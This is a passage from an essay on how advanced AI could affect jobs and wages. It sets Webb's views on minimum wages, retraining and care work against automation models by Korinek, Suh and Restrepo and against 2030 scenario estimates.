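The second half of the story also depends on the investment boom ending. A cotton mill was finished once the owner had built it and filled it with machines, but if AI keeps improving, firms may keep finding more work to automate, and capital could stay scarce for much longer. Entrepreneurs would also have to keep finding profitable uses for people's skills, as Webb expects them to.

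### Minimum wages, education and retraining

Webb discussed several policies in the interview but didn't set out a programme for government. He said the minimum wage would become "really, really important" if the free market left people working more hours than they wanted for too little money.

He starts from how a worker and an employer split the value of what the worker produces. Suppose a care assistant adds £20 an hour to a company's income and earns £12. A minimum wage of £14 moves £2 an hour from the company to the worker, and the company still gains by employing her. But if she adds only £13, the company loses money and may cut the job. Webb acknowledged that economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment overall, but said labour economists largely agree that they matter a great deal for inequality among the low-paid. A minimum wage does little for a graduate who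 can't get hired, so it wouldn't address the main harm that the American data suggest so far.

Webb put more hope in education. He expected language models to make teaching cheaper and more personal, and thought nearly everyone could eventually reach something like today's college level. He said that making sure this is available to everyone should be "one of the first tasks of societies".

He was much less hopeful about existing universities. While in government he had tried to get them to train more experts in fields such as AI. He said Oxford took about 300 undergraduates a year for English and about 30 for computer science, and Cambridge's course on natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, had 15 places. Expanding one subject usually means shrinking another, and the academics who would lose students have a vote. That was partly why Webb left government to start Quantum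 Leap.

The content of education may matter as much as the number of people who receive it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers have done better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Sending more people through conventional degrees could therefore prepare them for the work that AI does best. Webb seems to have anticipated some of this, since he expected college to involve less sitting still with a book.

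Another problem with retraining is that nobody knows which jobs to train people for. Chandar asks whether a receptionist and a software developer who lose their jobs should both become nurses, and notes that researchers don't yet know how personalised AI teaching will change retraining.

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Benjamin Hyman and colleagues compared people who took government-funded training in the US between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only help with job searches. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, but by about a quarter less than it did for others. Those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained less than those who chose more general training. The benefits came mostly from recent years when employers were short of staff, so the same courses might help less during a hiring slump.

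These results support helping people who lose their jobs, but give little reason to expect retraining to make up for all they lose. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's effects will be uneven and that policy should be targeted and adaptable rather than sweeping. That is close to Webb's position, but if much of the harm falls on beginners, support only for people who have been laid off would miss many of them.

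### Keeping AI cheap

Webb also wanted governments to keep the price of AI low, so that its benefits would reach a student in a poor country as well as a bank. He compared access to language models with telephone bandwidth, which people always want more of. He thought it takes around ten competing suppliers to bring prices close to cost. Even with several suppliers, one can have a near-monopoly among programmers if its model is clearly the best at writing code.

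Safety rules could make this worse. Webb took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but worried about rules that mainly stop new companies from building models the same size as existing ones. If such rules left only a few suppliers, he expected governments to cap their prices and profits, as Britain does with water companies.

A price cap can discourage research, so he suggested one that halves every year and lets the supplier keep the difference between the cap and its costs. If the cap on a given amount of use falls from £100 to £50 and the supplier cuts its costs to £30, it keeps £20. The next year the cap is £25, so it has to cut costs further. Regulators would need to guess how fast costs can fall, and to stop suppliers from meeting the cap by offering a worse model.

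### Basic income and more pessimistic economists

Webb rejected the argument that machines will soon leave masses of people with nothing useful to do and that governments must therefore urgently introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thought people would find other work. He didn't oppose basic income itself, and someone who shares his forecast could still want one to reduce poverty or support people between jobs.

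Economists who take the possibility of collapsing wages more seriously have proposed larger changes. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs argue that if machines drive wages down far enough, societies will need to distribute income in some other way, through benefits or wider ownership of capital. Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider how governments could pay for this in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). Wage taxes would raise less as human work lost its value, so they suggest relying first on consumption taxes and later, if AI systems came to use much of what the economy produces, on taxing those systems directly.

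Webb's minimum wage and education proposals help people mainly through their jobs, so they would help much less if employers no longer needed most workers. The proposals from Korinek and his co-authors would still give people an income. A government unsure which forecast is right could expand training now and prepare payments that would grow if wages started to fall.

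## Whether people keep paid work once AI can do most tasks

Most of Webb's argument concerns years in which AI can do some of people's work but not most of it. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that the same economic reasoning still applies if AI later automates 90% of cognitive tasks, because businesses will look for ways to earn more from the work that only people can do. He compared this with the long decline of American farm work.

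Webb put "big emphasis" on the word "cognitive". A carer for an old person, for example, has to be in the room and help them physically. He didn't think parents would leave their children with robots, and he expected most families to choose a human carer for an elderly relative if they could get one.

Webb thought there might not be enough people to meet this demand. People spend up to 25 years in education and often retire early, so they may work for only 30 or 40 years of an 80-year life. Some stay at home to raise children, and many work part-time. He supposed, for illustration, that the economy ends up with one full-time worker for every five people. That worker would have to supply all the human teaching and care that the five wanted. Ageing raises the demand for care and reduces the number of people who can provide it.

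Webb, who has been a choral conductor and organ scholar, also expects demand for human performers. He said that in many genres AI could already produce music that experts couldn't tell from music made by people. He expects live performance, and music with a person's story behind it, to become more valuable because anyone can have unlimited amounts of AI music.

### Shorter hours and the price of empathy

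Webb expects working hours to keep falling. By his figures, American workers averaged 70 hours a week in 1870 and average 35 today. If people take some of their extra wealth as free time, demand for human work can fall a lot without leaving anyone involuntarily unemployed. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues similarly in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026) that 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve the same total hours of work.

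However, the two differ in who gets paid. Someone who goes from 35 hours a week to 21 keeps the same weekly pay only if their hourly wage rises by two-thirds. In Webb's account, people cut their hours because they had grown richer. Shorter hours may make labour a little scarcer, but they are mostly a result of high wages rather than a reason to expect them.

Webb expects "tonnes of demand" but not much money for people who only add empathy to an AI's skill, as in his example of family doctors. He cited the Harvard economist David Deming, who found that only jobs needing both technical and social skills had seen outstanding wage growth in recent decades, while jobs needing social skills alone had about average growth. An AI that supplies the technical skill could move many professionals from the first group to the second.

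Employment and pay have moved in opposite directions before. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compare two kinds of American clerk over about four decades. Scanners and software took over inventory clerks' hardest tasks, such as tracking and pricing stock, so more people could do the job. Employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks and kept the difficult ones, and their wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. Care work could add jobs, as Webb expects, while its wages fall, as they did for inventory clerks.

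### Comparative advantage and the cost of computing

Economists often use comparative advantage, a term Webb didn't use in the interview, to explain why people would still have work if AI were better at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make by giving up the least of other things. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives an example in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because his time is worth more to him spent on deals.

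Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 reports or 10 care plans, and a person can produce one report or half a care plan in an hour. The AI produces far more of either in an hour, but each care plan it writes uses time that could have produced 10 reports. A person could have produced only two reports in the time it takes them to write a care plan, so people should write the care plans.

How much people can earn is a separate question from whether they can find work. An hour of computing produces as many care plans as 20 hours of human work. If computing costs $200 an hour, no one will pay a person more than $10 an hour for plans of the same quality. If it costs $20, the limit is $1. At that rate, the person still has a comparative advantage in care plans and can find work, but can't live on the pay.

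Smith argues that computing needn't become cheap in this way. The more AI can do, the more its best uses are worth, and anyone who uses computing for care plans gives up those best uses. If an hour of computing could earn $2,000 in engineering, the limit on the care planner's wage would rise to $100. But Smith says people are sure of good jobs only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy or land doesn't protect them, because people need both.

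A low wage would also matter less if prices fell, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I'm worried about job loss* suggests. Suppose someone earned $20 an hour and spent half of it on rent and energy. If AI makes everything else 95% cheaper, what they used to buy for $20 now costs $10.50. A wage of $10 then buys nearly as much as $20 did, but a wage of $1 buys less than a tenth as much, because rent and energy still cost $10.

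Rent and energy could even become more expensive if data centres compete for them. Smith points out that horses disappeared from cities because the land under their stables and the time people spent looking after them became more valuable for other things, not because horses became expensive to feed. He expects governments to step in before AI prices people out of energy and food, and favours some limits on data centres. Comparative advantage alone wouldn't stop people from being priced out. People still keep horses for pleasure, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

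### When machines can do every task

Webb called some academic economists "pessimistic" because they expect AI to do little for growth. He said nearly everyone on a panel of leading economists doubted that AI would have a very large effect on GDP in the near future. This dispute is separate from the one over wages, since economists who expect AI to push down wages often expect very fast growth as well. Webb expects AI to have a large effect on growth, but thinks growth of 30% a year indefinitely is unlikely.

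Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The tasks are complements. Labour can do any of them, but capital can do only the automated ones:

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if machines can do task i

y(i) = ℓ(i) if they can't

Here y(i) is how much of task i the economy gets done, and k(i) and ℓ(i) are the capital and labour it uses for that task.

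At first, automation raises wages because machines increase the output of some tasks, which makes the people who do the others more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the ones that are left. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, and an extra hour of labour is worth only as much as the machine time it could replace. In the model, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour.

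Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, which puts the threshold at about 82% of tasks automated. By then the wage has fallen by nearly two-thirds. Webb's 90% would be past the threshold unless capital had roughly doubled. The comparison is rough because Webb's figure leaves out physical work, but it shows that wages can collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do.

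In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, investment keeps up and wages rise indefinitely. When machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. Output then grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks undone, wages collapse but start to recover after about nine years, as capital builds up. If AI speeds up research enough, wages can grow again even after full automation, although shortages of land or minerals could eventually hold them back.

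Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. In the long run, the most a worker can earn is

W = A × C

where C is the computing needed to replace an hour of the worker's time and A is what a unit of computing adds to output. In the care-plan example, C is a twentieth of an hour and A is $200 an hour, which gives $10.

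The wage settles at or below that level while output keeps growing with the amount of computing, so the labour share falls towards zero. Suppose workers earn 60 and the owners of computing earn 40. If the owners' earnings then rise to 5,940 while workers still earn 60, the labour share falls from 60% to 1%, although no one's wage has gone down.

Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't keep people doing the essential work. If AI did some of it and people did the rest, AI's part would keep growing and people's part wouldn't. The human part would become so scarce that it would be worth using computing for that too. Only work the economy can grow without, perhaps hospitality or live performance, might stay entirely human, and wages for that work couldn't rise above the cost of automating it.

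This limit is distant. By Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Better algorithms could let AI do the same work with much less computing than that comparison suggests, but computing would still have to expand enormously before workers' share became negligible.

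Restrepo even argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as before, so in a competitive economy average wages outside the zone can't be lower than that. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it starts from an economy that already has plenty of capital, which makes labour scarce and wages high. In Restrepo's starting economy, people produce everything without computing. Workers in a real AI-free zone would need machines, land and energy, and would have to bid for them against firms that use AI. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help increase their supply.

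### How much people will pay for a human

Webb's forecast and these models differ mainly over whether there will still be tasks that only people can do, how much extra buyers will pay for a person to do the work, and how fast capital replaces labour.

Korinek and Suh include "nostalgic jobs", which society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests and judges. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Webb's carers, teachers and performers would count as nostalgic jobs. But Korinek and Suh warn that the preference for humans may not last, since it would be hard to insist on human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer.

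Restrepo doubts that the preference is strong even in care. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, never tires and is always available, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better medical treatment because it lacked "the human touch". His argument seems convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much weaker for a choir, where the audience is paying to hear people sing. Care is somewhere in between, since an old person may not mind who does the laundry but may care a great deal about who comes to talk.

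The extra amount that buyers will pay for a human sets the wage. If the cost of computing would hold a care planner's wage to $1 an hour, but clients will pay $14 an hour more for a human, the planner can earn up to $15. Competition from other displaced workers could push that down. A family living on falling wages may also be unable to afford a human and have to accept the machine. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, adds that people who lose office jobs may not be well placed to move into physical and social work.

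Some future work may be hard to imagine now. Autor and Thompson note that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. They are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. New work can also be short-lived. For a while, teams of humans and computers played better chess than either alone, but eventually the humans no longer improved the computers' play.

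### Robots and physical work

In emphasizing cognitive tasks, Webb assumes that physical work will be harder to automate. Tawil reports that even people alarmed about AI's effect on office jobs tend to see robotics as an obstacle to full automation, and think construction and food service workers are probably safe for the immediate future. Korinek and Suh, however, think progress in robotics is likely to expose varied manual jobs to the same wave of AI that affects office work. Autor and Thompson mention that Amazon is trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades.

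Robots could succeed in warehouses and still be unable to do care work, and Webb never expected lifting boxes to be the future of human work. A carer has to lift a frail person who may be frightened or in pain, in a home not arranged for a robot, and a mistake could injure someone. If robots do learn to do that safely, Webb's argument can no longer rely on their being clumsy and will depend on people wanting a human carer.

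### Wages and labour's share by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. It separates workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals and office staff, from everyone else. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

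| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

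In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises even though the labour share falls by a quarter, from 60% of GDP to 45%. GDP is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn about the same in total (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Office workers lose heavily, while people in other jobs gain.

Whether the average wage rises depends on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 30% higher than without AI if capital can expand freely, but 9% lower if capital responds only weakly to higher returns. The labour share falls in both cases, to 49% and 41% respectively, so we can't infer from a falling labour share whether workers are getting poorer.

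These scenarios are conditional, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. One of those colleagues, the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new cognitive tasks for people, which Webb would dispute. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so the large wage gains outside office work depend on physical jobs staying hard to automate. It also assumes that displaced office workers who find another kind of job immediately earn the going wage there, which is more optimistic than the lasting losses Webb described after plant closures.

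A falling labour share could still threaten workers through politics. Autor and Thompson consider a future in which human labour loses all its scarcity value and most people have nothing to sell. They fear that democracy might not last long if most citizens seemed to be claimants rather than contributors. They also fear that a crisis could come while people still had jobs, if labour's share fell steeply within a decade or two. Webb relies on democracies to keep the pace of change manageable, so such a fall could weaken the protection he is counting on.
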